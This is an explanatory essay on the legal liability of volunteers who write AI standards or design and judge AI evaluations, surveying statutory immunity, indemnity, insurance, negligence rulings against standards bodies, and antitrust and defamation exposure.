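# Legal liability and protection of volunteers on AI standards and evaluation bodies

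## Who serves on these bodies, and the four kinds of protection

Volunteers write a large share of the technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and help to design and judge tests of AI systems. Liability here means having to pay personally for a loss that this work caused. A standards body is an organisation whose committees write technical standards, usually by consensus and mostly with unpaid members. An evaluation body tests AI systems, sets the tests or judges the results. A volunteer is anyone the body does not pay for the work beyond expenses, even if an employer pays their salary meanwhile. Statutes define "volunteer" more narrowly, and the difference matters a good deal.

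A standard or test result can cost a company sales, and a bad standard can lead to injury. Either harm may result in a lawsuit, and the claimant can name individuals as well as the organisation. Little law deals specifically with AI volunteers. Most of the rules developed around older standards bodies, nonprofit boards and expert panels, so applying them to AI means arguing by analogy.

### The bodies

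The main international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up jointly in 2017. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as the committee's secretariat. Volunteers comment on drafts, debate them in working groups and, in some cases, edit a standard from first draft to publication. They normally join through a national standards body, which runs a "mirror" committee to decide the country's position. According to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), members of Luxembourg's national committee take part in both the international work and its European counterpart. Germany's DIN also runs a mirror committee for the European work.

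That European counterpart is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC established in 2021. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* names the Danish standards body as the committee's secretariat. The European Commission has asked the committee for standards to support the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the Union's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This "presumption of conformity" gives the committee's work unusual legal weight. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first standard to have its reference published was EN 18286:2026, on quality management.

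About 200 registered participants from 22 European countries came to the committee's plenary in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). With that many participants, a claimant would struggle to trace one sentence of a standard to one person. Individual contributions are easier to trace in smaller groups. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already-active experts to finish six of its most delayed drafts. The drafts still go to the working groups for comment and then to public enquiry, but fewer people now write them.

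IEEE, the engineers' professional association, also runs AI working groups. Under IEEE's *Policies and Procedures for Artificial Intelligence Working Groups* (2021), the members are organisations (companies, government agencies, universities), and each sends a representative. A group can also invite an individual technical expert to at most three meetings per project.

Industry benchmark consortia build shared tests. ISO lists one of them, MLCommons, as an organisation in liaison with SC 42. Consortium volunteers, many of them employees of member companies, typically write test items, agree on scoring rules and review results. Nonprofit evaluators run tests themselves and publish their findings on named models. Outsiders may write questions for them or grade the answers.

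Governments also appoint panels. According to *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* in The Brussels Times, the European Commission has named a 60-member Scientific Panel and a separate Advisory Forum to help enforce the AI Act, both with two-year terms. The Scientific Panel's subjects include evaluation methods and the classification of models, so its advice could affect a single identifiable company. California has working groups, and the United Nations has a scientific panel. A public appointment can subject a member to rules that do not apply to private committees.

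### Five roles

The legal answer depends more on what the person did than on which body they did it for.

- A committee member comments and votes on a text that many people wrote. A claimant has to show that this one person's conduct caused the loss, which is hard.
- A chair or other officer runs the process. IEEE's procedures for its AI groups forbid officers to act in bad faith or to put an outside party's interest above IEEE's. The chair must also be objective and must let every side express its views. A company that loses a vote can turn each of those duties into a specific allegation.
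- A test author writes the questions or the scoring code. If the complaint is careless work, the work is easy to connect with its author.
- A panel judge decides that a named product passed or failed. A wrong verdict can damage one company's reputation, so the claim is more likely to be about the statement than about the method.
- A board member governs the organisation, and may vote to publish a result or to buy insurance. Many protective rules have this person in mind.

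Herman explains in *Liability and the Board*, a guide for American nonprofits, that every US state has a statute limiting volunteers' liability in some respect, but that some of these statutes cover only directors and officers. In those states, a volunteer who spends two hundred hours a year writing test questions may have less protection than a board member who attends four meetings.

People also hold more than one role. A board member who writes part of the test acts as a test author, and a protection that covers only board decisions may not cover that work.

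Names are easier to find than many volunteers assume. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists SC 42's working group convenors with their national bodies, and its record of past meetings links project editors to the standards they edited.

### Who pays the volunteer

Volunteer statutes apply most clearly to an unpaid individual with no employer in the background, but that person is often the least likely to find anyone to pay a lawyer. An employee sent by a company is in the opposite position. The company may have both the money and a reason to defend its engineer, but its commercial interest lets the other side allege a commercial motive.

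A body's rules affect which of these a person is. In IEEE's individual process, participants act on their own qualifications and experience under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*. In its entity process, a representative may act on the instructions of the organisation that appointed them. Such instructions help a claimant argue that the employer is responsible too. IEEE SA also requires everyone to disclose their employer and anyone else who supports their participation, directly or indirectly, and those who fail to do so can lose the right to take part. The disclosures help the committee spot a dominant interest, and a litigant could later ask to see them.

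JTC 21 keeps a less detailed record. The European Commission, replying to an inquiry into the committee's transparency, wrote that its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who said what outside the official minutes without consent. Members are still fairly easy to identify. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found 143 people who said publicly that they took part, largely through their own online profiles. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed for more openness in her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

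It is unclear how many of these people are really volunteers. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 corporate representatives and 24 consultants, together 55 per cent of the people it found. The European Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of respondents. The first count covers only people who advertise their membership and the second only those who answered the survey, and a freelance consultant could be classed with industry or as an independent. Neither count shows who was paying for each person's time, which is the first thing a lawyer would want to know.

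Experts on a stipend fall between the other two groups. The European Commission (2025) points to StandICT.eu, a programme that funds "experts in need". *Ongoing and past projects*, by the European consumer standards body ANEC, advises organisations without suitable staff to contract an outside expert to represent them, and mentions ministries, private foundations and StandICT as sources of funding. Such an expert may look like a volunteer to the rest of the committee but have a contract with a charity. That contract is the first place to look for a promise to cover legal costs, though it may not contain one.

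### How a person becomes liable alongside the organisation

Incorporation separates an organisation's debts from the property of the people who run it. If a court orders a nonprofit corporation to pay, the creditor normally collects only from the corporation. Herman puts this first among the reasons board members rarely pay.

People can still be liable for wrongs they commit themselves. Someone who writes a false and damaging statement about a company has committed the wrong personally, and in common-law countries it is generally no defence that they wrote it for a nonprofit. The organisation may also be liable because the person acted on its behalf. The claimant can then sue both, and in some places can collect the whole sum from either. Herman lists personal participation in a wrong among the situations that expose a board member to liability, along with intentional harm, fraud and transactions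 in which the member had a substantial financial interest.

She calls the overall risk small but hard to quantify, and gives no figures. She is writing about board members, who mostly make decisions that others carry out. Test authors and panel judges do the work themselves, so by her own criterion they are closer to any wrong that occurs, and it would be a mistake to apply her reassurance to them.

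Claimants have practical reasons to name individuals too. A volunteer with a house to protect may press the organisation to settle. An engineer's employer may have far more money than the nonprofit. Claimants can also get documents and testimony more easily from a defendant than from a non-party.

Defending a lawsuit can cost a volunteer money even if they win. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers whatever the outcome, although some states make an exception for certain suits over public speech. English courts usually order the loser to pay part of the winner's costs, but that money comes at the end of the case. A volunteer who did nothing wrong still needs a lawyer within weeks, to answer the complaint before the court's deadline.

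Volunteers can face legal bills even if nobody sues them. A subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, can reach a committee member with ten years of email about a draft standard. Protection against liability is little help here, because a subpoena is not a claim for damages.

### The four protections

Immunity is a legal rule that defeats a claim against a person, regardless of who would have paid it. The best-known American example is the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, a federal statute that shields some volunteers from liability for ordinary negligence. Many immunities do not cover gross negligence, which is carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake.

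Indemnity is a promise by an organisation to pay a person's legal costs, settlements or damages. The person can still be sued. Herman reports that most nonprofits' bylaws contain such a promise for board members. IEEE also has an indemnity. Which volunteers can rely on an indemnity depends on its wording.

Under an insurance contract, an insurer pays for specified kinds of claim, up to a limit. Herman distinguishes general liability cover, for bodily injury and property damage; professional liability cover, for negligence in professional services; and directors' and officers' insurance, for wrongful management decisions. A complaint about a badly built safety test looks most like a professional liability claim, while a complaint about the decision to publish looks more like a directors' and officers' claim. A small nonprofit may well have bought only one of these three types.

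Defence funding pays for lawyers while the case is still running. Lawyers call it advancement when the organisation provides it before anyone knows whether the person is entitled to indemnity. Defence funding can also come from an insurer, an employer or a legal defence fund.

This example, with invented figures, shows the order in which the protections apply. A committee member faces a negligence claim for $300,000, and the lawyer costs $10,000 a month. After six months the judge dismisses the claim because a volunteer statute bars it.

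Defence funding is the first protection to apply, starting in the first month. It pays the member's legal bills as they arrive, which would otherwise take $10,000 a month from the member's savings. An organisation that advances the money commonly asks the member to promise in writing to repay it if they turn out not to qualify. Defence funding does not cover damages.

Immunity takes effect in month six, and only because a lawyer argued for it. It reduces the $300,000 to zero but leaves the $60,000 legal bill unchanged. Indemnity comes afterwards, when the organisation refunds the $60,000 if the member paid the lawyer. The organisation would probably refuse if the member had acted in bad faith, and it could not pay if it lacked the money.

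Insurance can take effect early or late, depending on whether the insurer pays the lawyer directly or reimburses the organisation. Its weak point is the policy limit. Suppose that no statute applied and the member settled in month six for the full $300,000, under a policy with a $250,000 limit. Herman notes that some policies pay defence costs on top of the limit, while others deduct them from it. Under the first kind, the insurer pays $250,000 towards the settlement, leaving a gap of $50,000. Under the second, the $60,000 already spent on lawyers reduces the limit to $190,000, and the gap is $110,000. The organisation's indemnity should cover the gap, but if the organisation is insolvent, the member owes it.

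A volunteer can therefore have strong immunity and still lose $60,000, or have a generous indemnity from a body that has no money. People who ask only "am I covered?" tend to get a yes that refers to just one of the four kinds of protection.

### An invented case

The rules are easier to compare when applied to the same example. An American nonprofit corporation, tax-exempt as a charity, tests AI models for safety and publishes the results, naming the developers. It has a small budget, a few paid staff and three outside helpers whom it calls volunteers.

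- A is an academic who wrote part of the test in spare time. The nonprofit pays A's travel expenses and nothing else.
- B is an engineer at an AI company, which pays B's normal salary for the hours B spends on the nonprofit's technical committee. The committee chose the pass mark.
- C is a retired specialist who sat on the panel that reviewed the model's answers and declared a fail. C receives a stipend of $5,000 a year from the nonprofit. Strictly speaking that makes C something other than a volunteer.

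A developer's model fails the test. The nonprofit publishes the result, and a customer cancels a contract with the developer. The developer sues the nonprofit and A, B and C for $2 million. It alleges that the scoring code counted some refusals of dangerous requests as failures, that the published result is therefore false, and that all four defendants were careless. It also alleges that B's employer sells a competing model and stood to gain from the failure.

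Nobody has yet established whether the scoring was wrong. None of the three sits on the nonprofit's board, and none asked to see its bylaws or insurance policies before agreeing to help.

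## Claims by people injured by products that met a standard

The developer in the invented case lost money. Companies in that position mostly have to rely on antitrust, trade or intellectual property law, as Verbruggen explains in *Tort liability for standards development in the United States and European Union* (2019). People who are physically injured normally sue for negligence instead. American courts have decided a fair number of such claims against standards bodies, mostly about swimming pools, blood and buildings.

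An injured person may have reason to sue the body that wrote the standard instead of the manufacturer. The manufacturer may be insolvent, or may have a defence because the law required it to follow the standard. Verbruggen adds that the standards body may have better insurance.

### What the claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts, and it fails if any one is missing.

- **Duty of care.** The defendant must have had a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards this claimant. A judge decides this, by weighing such things as how foreseeable the injury was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how heavy a burden a duty would impose.
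- **Breach.** The defendant must have taken less care than a reasonable person would have. A standard can turn out to be wrong without anyone having been careless, so the evidence is usually about what the committee knew and when.
- **Causation.** The carelessness must have led to the injury. If the manufacturer never used the standard, this is hard to show. Pool & Spa News' *Lawsuit Against APSP, S.R. Smith Dismissed* describes a diving case in which the builder had followed drawings on the box the pool liner came in and did not claim to have consulted the trade association's standard.
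- **Loss.** In these cases that means bodily injury or damage to property.

Verbruggen found that most claims over standards ended before trial, usually because the judge decided that the standards body owed the claimant no duty of care. If the judge does find a duty, the body can still win, but a jury may hear the case, and many defendants would rather settle.

### Duties that come from offering protection

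American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from dangers they did not create, so nobody was obliged to write a safety standard for swimming pools, for example. But a person who chooses to provide protection must do it with reasonable care. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, is the usual source for this rule. The Restatement is not a statute, and each state's courts decide whether to adopt the section.

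Section 324A applies when someone provides a service to another party and should recognise that a third person's safety depends on it. A careless provider is liable for the third person's physical harm if at least one of these is also true:

- the carelessness increased the danger;
- the provider had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person;
- the harm happened because the other party or the third person relied on the service.

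In a pool case, the pool builder receives the service and the swimmer is the third person. The rule covers both free and paid services, so being a volunteer is no defence at this stage, although a volunteer statute may provide one later. Section 43 of the newer Restatement (Third) has a similar rule for services that the provider knows, or should know, will reduce a risk, which looks easier to prove than the older test.

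### Where courts found a duty

The pool cases concern the National Spa and Pool Institute (NSPI), an American trade association that published "suggested minimum standards" for home pools. Kenneth Halpern bought a house in Alabama with a pool that met them. In 1988 he dived from the pool's diving board, broke his neck, and died some months later. His estate argued that NSPI should not have approved a diving board for a pool of that size. The trial judge ruled for NSPI, and the estate appealed.

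On appeal, the Supreme Court of Alabama held in *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990) that NSPI did owe a duty. Halpern had never heard of the standards, but the judges thought it enough if the builder had relied on them. NSPI had written that it studied consumers' needs and that safety was a basic consideration. It argued that the standards were a voluntary consensus and that it did not control its members, but the judges said neither point removed the duty. They sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether NSPI had been careless.

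*Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc.* (2000), in the Washington Court of Appeals, concerned Shawn Meneely, who was 16 in 1991 when a dive from a "jump board" left him paralysed. The standards of the National Spa and Pool Institute (NSPI) allowed that board on that type of pool. In 1974 a research firm hired by NSPI had reported that the water alone could not be relied on to slow a diver enough. An NSPI subcommittee reasoned that, since few divers were hurt, they must be steering upwards with their hands. NSPI kept the standard and published a brochure on steering. The jury held NSPI responsible for 60 per cent of the $11 million in damages, or $6.6 million.

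The appeal judges upheld the verdict under Washington's rule on voluntary rescues, because no Washington court had yet adopted section 324A. They stressed that manufacturers followed NSPI's standards, and that any manufacturer that stopped selling the board for these pools would have lost business to the others. The judges also refused to apply a six-year time limit that protects people who design a particular structure. The owner had bought the board 17 years before the accident, and a committee member could easily have left by then.

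The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB) had more power over its members than NSPI had over its own. William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, before a direct test for the virus was available. He argued that the AABB should have recommended indirect tests, such as one for a hepatitis marker that many infected donors also carried. The jury agreed and held the AABB responsible for 30 per cent of his $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000.

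The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld that result in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). The AABB inspected and accredited blood banks, and New Jersey accepted its inspections in place of the state's own, so a bank that failed one could lose its licence. The AABB argued that it had merely taken the wrong side of a scientific dispute. The court replied that a harm can be foreseeable before the evidence for it is conclusive.

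A Massachusetts judge reached a similar view of duty in 2024, in a case against the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire safety codes. A firefighters' union alleged that NFPA's standard for protective clothing included a 40-hour ultraviolet test that only materials containing PFAS could pass. PFAS are a group of chemicals, some of them linked to cancer. According to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Labor* (2024), the judge let the negligence claim proceed because NFPA could foresee that manufacturers would follow its standard. At that stage he had to assume that the union's allegations were true.

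The claims never went to trial. In October 2025 both sides asked the court to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Government's *New Firefighters’ Gear Standard Resolves Lawsuit, Union Says* (2025) reports that the union said a new standard had resolved the dispute. NFPA said the evidence exchanged in the case had shown that the claims had no basis, according to FireRescue1's *IAFF asks court to dismiss lawsuits against NFPA over PPE standards*.

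### Where courts found none

NFPA won an earlier case, Commerce and Industry Insurance v. Grinnell (1999), in which the owners of property damaged in a warehouse fire blamed its standards. The court held that NFPA owed them no duty because it did not control which of its standards a city wrote into its building code, or whether a builder complied. Lawyers sometimes cite NFPA as an example of a body with no duty, but that has been only partly correct since the 2024 ruling.

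The Illinois Appellate Court's *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber Co* (1999) arose from a roof collapse that injured three carpenters. The company that supplied the wooden trusses had included a bracing guide, the "Green Sheet", from a trade association called the Truss Plate Institute. When the carpenters sued the supplier, it tried to make the institute pay part of the damages. Two of the three judges found that the institute owed no duty. The sheet contained "tentative recommendations" and a disclaimer of responsibility, and the institute could not make anyone follow it. The supplier also had a newer, fuller version of the guide before the accident and had not given it to the carpenters.

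The dissenting judge thought the majority had accepted the institute's description of the sheet too readily. He regarded the sheet as an assembly plan, since it reproduced 18 pages of instructions with 18 engineering drawings. He had a point, because any organisation can print the word "guide" on a document. Standards bodies should be cautious about relying on the majority's view of disclaimers, especially as the majority limited its ruling to the facts of the case.

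California's Court of Appeal also found no duty in N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks (1999), which involved the same association and kind of injury as Snyder's case. According to Verbruggen, the judges relied on the lack of scientific agreement about the tests and the need to keep enough blood available, and feared that liability would discourage debate. Courts in Louisiana, New York and Virginia have followed New Jersey instead, so the outcome can depend on the state where the claimant sues.

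### Control, and where it stops explaining the results

The main idea behind these rulings, which Verbruggen calls the "control thesis", is that a standards body owes a duty if it can direct others to follow its standard or check whether they do. This explains why the AABB lost in New Jersey, why the Truss Plate Institute won, and why NFPA won the warehouse case. Such control is probably the best single predictor of how a judge will rule.

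It does not explain the pool cases or the firefighters' case, where neither NSPI nor NFPA could force anyone to comply. In each, the claimant complained that the standard itself approved or required the dangerous thing, and that manufacturers could be expected to follow it. NSPI had earlier won a case over its failure to warn people, brought by a New Jersey swimmer who dived into shallow water. The Alabama judges distinguished that case because the swimmer had not alleged that the standard itself was careless.

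A committee also faces much more legal risk if it learned of a danger in its own standard than if it made an honest mistake. Other trade associations warned the Washington judges that liability would discourage safety research. The judges called their ruling narrow, because NSPI had commissioned the 1974 research itself and then left the standard unchanged.

### Heidt's case against this liability

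Heidt (2010), in *Damned for Their Judgment*, argues that courts should not let juries judge these decisions unless the body acted in bad faith. He starts from the fact that every safety standard trades one risk against another. A deeper pool is safer for divers but increases the risk of drowning. A jury sees the injured diver but not the people whom shallower water saved from drowning. A later jury in a drowning case could find the same body careless for recommending too much depth.

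He then compares standards bodies with government. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission makes the same trade-offs, and nobody can sue it for negligence over the result. NSPI's members were volunteers who gained nothing directly from choosing a pool depth. The information in a standard is useful even to people who never paid for it, so if the people who write standards must bear the full cost of their mistakes, they will produce too little of it.

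His main evidence is NSPI's history. It went bankrupt after the Meneely judgment, and by autumn 2002 it faced more than $50 million in tort damages. The law firm Crowell & Moring says NSPI filed in late August 2002 to avoid defending several such claims.

Heidt also thinks that the more compulsory a standard becomes, the more its author resembles a government agency, and the stronger the case for protecting it from liability. Courts, by contrast, treat a body's power over an industry as a reason to impose a duty. The dissenting judge in New Jersey took much the same view of the AABB as Heidt. The majority answered that the AABB was not accountable to the public or to any branch of government, and that its members were protecting an industry with about $1 billion in annual revenue.

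There is a good case for liability, and much of it comes from the evidence in Meneely. Heidt's drowning example is about deeper pools, but NSPI could have kept the depth and withdrawn its approval of the jump board without causing any drownings. A consulting engineer urged it to withdraw the approval in 1982, and NSPI answered that a running dive from the side was just as forceful. An error in an industry-wide standard also affects most of the industry's products, and a manufacturer that corrects it alone may lose sales. Heidt acknowledges that local pool builders often have insurance with modest limits, so without a claim against NSPI, someone with Meneely's injuries might collect very little.

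Heidt seems right about close calls, where informed people disagreed and the committee had to choose. His argument is much weaker when a body has its own evidence of a danger and keeps the standard anyway. A good-faith test might protect the body even then. NSPI's subcommittee, for example, may have sincerely believed in steering upwards. His evidence that liability stops people writing standards is also weak, since NSPI emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 under a new name and set up a separate organisation to develop standards. Lawmakers could adopt his rule by statute.

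### Suing the member as well

All these rulings are about organisations. Verbruggen expressly leaves individual participants out of his study. Under ordinary American agency law, someone acting for an organisation is personally liable to an outsider only if they breached their own duty to that outsider, not just a duty to the organisation.

Suing a committee member under section 324A is difficult because the claimant would have to show that the member, and not just the body, undertook to protect people like the claimant. Casting one vote among forty rarely amounts to such an undertaking. The risk is greater for someone who personally inspected the product, wrote the dangerous provision alone, or hid evidence from the rest of the committee.

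The older cases fit this pattern. In Halpern's case, NSPI's standard listed the names and employers of the committee that wrote it, but the appeal concerned only NSPI. In Meneely's case, the man who had chaired NSPI's standards committee in 1974 testified as a witness. Snyder did sue individuals, including several doctors and the executive director of the local blood centre, but all of them settled or won dismissal before the trial. Dr Bove, who spoke for the AABB on AIDS, is not on the list of named defendants. He wrote in one internal memo that the most the AABB could do was "buy time", and his memos became some of the most damaging evidence against it.

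Torrey v. Infectious Diseases Society of America shows the kind of allegations it takes to sue panel members personally. In 2017, patients with Lyme disease sued in federal court in Texas, naming the society, several health insurers, and doctors who had served on the panel that wrote the society's 2006 treatment guideline. The patients alleged that insurers had paid some of these doctors as consultants, and that the guideline gave insurers an excuse to refuse long courses of antibiotics. Their main claims were under racketeering and antitrust law, and they later added misrepresentation.

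No claim against the doctors reached a jury. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the misrepresentation claims, ruling that the guideline expressed medical opinions and not false statements of fact. Anyone relying on the case should check these details in the court's opinion.

The panel members won, but only after about six years of litigation. An allegation about money from interested companies kept them in the case, and a claimant could make the same allegation about a volunteer whose employer sells AI models. The distinction between opinion and fact helps people who write recommendations more than people who write tests, because a published score looks like a statement of fact.

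### An AI standard and an AI test result

No court appears to have ruled on whether people who write AI safety standards or published AI evaluations owe a duty of care to those injured by an AI system, so any answer has to rely on analogy.

Suppose a voluntary standard says that 200 test questions are enough to check an AI system that recommends drug doses. A hospital's system passes, then recommends a wrong dose that injures a patient. To show that the standards body owed a duty of care, the patient would cite the Alabama and Massachusetts rulings, since developers could be expected to follow the standard. The standards body would cite the Illinois ruling and argue that it controlled nobody. If it also certified systems against the standard, its position would be more like the AABB's.

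Government adoption of the standard could help either side. The New Jersey judges treated the state's reliance on the AABB as a sign of the AABB's power, but the court in the warehouse case treated the city's freedom to choose among NFPA's standards as a sign that NFPA had no power.

Breach would depend on what the committee knew. If it had seen a study showing that a 200-question test missed serious errors, the patient would have an argument like Meneely's. If experts disagreed about how many questions were enough, which is quite likely in a field this young, the California ruling would help the committee.

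Causation would be harder to prove than in a pool case. An expert can measure a pool and calculate a dive, but an AI system may answer the same question differently on different days, and its developer may have changed it since the test. Standards for how a company manages its work, such as the European one on quality management, would be even harder to link to a particular injury. Verbruggen notes that courts have decided very few cases about such standards.

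Many harms from AI, such as a rejected job application or a lost investment, are not physical, so section 324A would not help the claimant.

A test result concerns one named product, which connects its authors more closely to the injury. In a variation of the invented case, A's scoring code makes the opposite mistake and records dangerous answers as refusals. The model passes, a company buys it because of the result, and it gives a worker instructions for mixing cleaning chemicals. The mixture injures him. The Illinois judges discussed a California case, FNS Mortgage, in which a trade association had to use reasonable care in inspecting and listing products. The worker would argue that the nonprofit's testing was the same kind of work. The nonprofit would reply that it published research for anyone to read and did not provide a service to the buyer. That reply would be weaker if the developer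 had commissioned the test, or if the nonprofit knew that buyers required a pass before purchase.

Of the three helpers, B faces the least risk of liability because B only joined a committee vote on the pass mark. A wrote the faulty code, so the breach is easy to trace to A, but A never dealt with the buyer or the worker and can argue that any duty belonged to the nonprofit. C judged this particular model and most resembles an inspector who approves a faulty product. The $5,000 stipend doesn't matter under section 324A, which covers both paid and unpaid work, but it may matter a great deal under a volunteer statute.

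All three would be worse off if someone reported the scoring error to them and the pass stayed on the website. Their conduct would then be close to NSPI's after 1974.

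## Claims by companies whose products are judged

American courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, such as sales lost over a standard or a test result. The developer in the invented case has so far alleged little more than carelessness, so its lawyers would consider stronger claims, namely antitrust, defamation (and the closely related claim of product disparagement), misuse of confidential information, and unauthorised access to the product.

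### Antitrust: what a company must prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company suing for damages has to prove three things.

- At least two separate parties made an agreement. It can be informal, and a jury can infer it from what people did.
- The agreement harmed competition in a market, and not just one competitor. Courts condemn price-fixing almost automatically, but in disputes over standards they usually weigh the harm against the benefits.
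- The company lost money as a result of that harm.

A winning antitrust claimant receives three times its loss, plus its legal fees. Each defendant is liable for the whole sum. The US Supreme Court ruled in Texas Industries (1981) that a defendant who pays cannot make the others contribute.

The statute applies to people as well as companies. In *IEEE, Antitrust, and Indemnification*, IEEE's lawyer, Lindsay (2005), told its members that they could be individually liable. He also noted that a 2004 act protecting standards organisations does not cover employees of companies likely to benefit directly from the standard.

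### The boiler letter

The leading case is the Supreme Court's decision in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (Blackmun, 1982). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit that relied heavily on volunteers, published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell too low. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a rival device with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer, switched to Hydrolevel.

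John James was a vice president of M&M and vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at the Hartford Steam Boiler insurance company. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get an unfavourable answer. Another M&M vice president sent it under his own name.

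Bradford Hoyt, the committee's secretary and a full-time ASME employee, passed the letter to Hardin as a matter of routine. A subcommittee chairman could answer alone if he treated the answer as "unofficial", so Hardin could answer a question he had helped to write. His reply implied that a time delay was unsafe. Hoyt signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery. M&M then instructed its sales staff to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

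Hydrolevel demanded a correction in March 1972. James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, suggested the warning paragraph that closed ASME's answer. The answer conceded that the code allowed time delays, but Hydrolevel still struggled to sell its device. ASME investigated in 1974, after the Wall Street Journal reported the story, and cleared all its officials without discovering James's part in the original letter. His part became known when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

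Hydrolevel sued ASME, Hartford and ITT, the conglomerate that had bought M&M, but not Hardin, James or Hoyt. M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000, which left ASME to face the trial alone. Judge Lumbard wrote on appeal that the jury had put the damages at $3.3 million and the trial judge had entered a judgment of $7.5 million. The appeal court ordered a new calculation, and after a second trial on damages ASME settled for $4.75 million.

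The Supreme Court held ASME liable because Hardin had "apparent authority". Under this rule, an organisation is liable for what someone does in its name if its own conduct leads outsiders to believe that the person speaks for it. ASME was liable even though Hardin was serving M&M's interests and ASME gained nothing. Blackmun reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its committees, and that liability would give it a reason to do so.

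Justice Powell, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the companies behind the scheme had paid $800,000 while a nonprofit faced a judgment large enough to destroy many organizations of its kind. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and the judgment arose from one dishonest answer. He was right that the result was lopsided, but ASME could have prevented it fairly cheaply. After the lawsuit it began publishing its interpretations, and the extra scrutiny led it to correct some of them.

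Hardin and James escaped liability because Hydrolevel did not sue them. Blackmun assumed that committee members who break antitrust law risk "personal civil liability". He also noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations. A member who gives an honest answer about safety is therefore in a much better position than Hardin was.

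The evidence included a 1973 M&M memo that recommended keeping James and praised his skill in getting code-writing bodies to "legislate" for M&M's benefit. If an engineer's performance review contained a similar sentence, a claimant's lawyer would probably read it to the jury.

### The packed vote

Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) concerned misconduct in a vote on a standard. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and competed with makers of steel conduit. It asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to list plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code. The responsible panel agreed in December 1979, but members at the 1980 annual meeting still had to approve the decision.

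Allied Tube, a steel conduit maker, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new NFPA members just before the meeting. According to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, Allied alone paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including its employees and sales agents. Lindsay's slides quote the courts as saying that group leaders directed the voters by walkie-talkie and hand signals. None of the steel group's voters spoke to explain their opposition to the proposal, which lost by four votes.

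A jury found that the packing of the meeting had subverted NFPA's consensus process and awarded $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. The trial judge threw out the verdict because governments routinely adopted the code, which in his view made NFPA "akin to a legislature", and antitrust law does not punish lobbying a legislature. The appeal court disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision by seven votes to two (Ballotpedia, *ALLIED TUBE & CONDUIT CORP. v. INDIAN HEAD, INC. (1988)*). Companies with a financial interest can therefore face antitrust claims for manipulating a private standards body, even if governments later turn its standards into law.

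Indian Head originally sued NFPA too but dropped that claim before trial. When someone has subverted a standards body's process, the body looks more like a victim than ASME did, since ASME sent out the misleading letter itself.

Committee members can still argue hard against a competitor's product. The two government agencies told the appeal court that giving a committee accurate technical information about a rival's safety problems would not generally break the law. The conduct that leads to trouble is more specific:

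- planning privately with one competitor how the committee will treat another;
- answering in the committee's name a question that you or your employer had a hand in asking;
- paying for people to join or attend so that they will vote your way;
- discussing prices, customers or which products to withhold from the market.

B, the engineer in the hypothetical case, is the most exposed of the three helpers because B's employer sells a competing model. A committee vote on the pass mark, with published reasons, would be weak evidence of a conspiracy, but an email from B's manager asking for a pass mark that the rival's model would miss would be strong evidence, particularly if B had discussed it with someone from a third company.

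Disputes over product testing can lead to antitrust claims. NSS Labs, a company that tested security software, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) and several software makers in 2018. TechTarget reports that the judge dismissed the claims, partly because NSS had not shown that the alleged conspiracy damaged the market or that AMTSO had taken part in it. NSS then stopped pursuing the case. Law360's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* reports that the judge denied AMTSO's request for legal fees in April 2020. The antitrust statutes entitle winning claimants, but not winning defendants, to legal fees.

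### Defamation and product disparagement

A company suing for defamation has to show that the defendant told someone else something false and factual about it, was at fault, and damaged its reputation. In the United States, a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true, which lawyers call "actual malice". A large AI developer would probably count as a public figure, but a small one might only need to prove carelessness.

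Product disparagement, or trade libel, covers false statements about the product itself. The company normally has to prove specific lost sales, and that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Defamation cases under English law are harder for authors, who generally have to prove that what they wrote was true.

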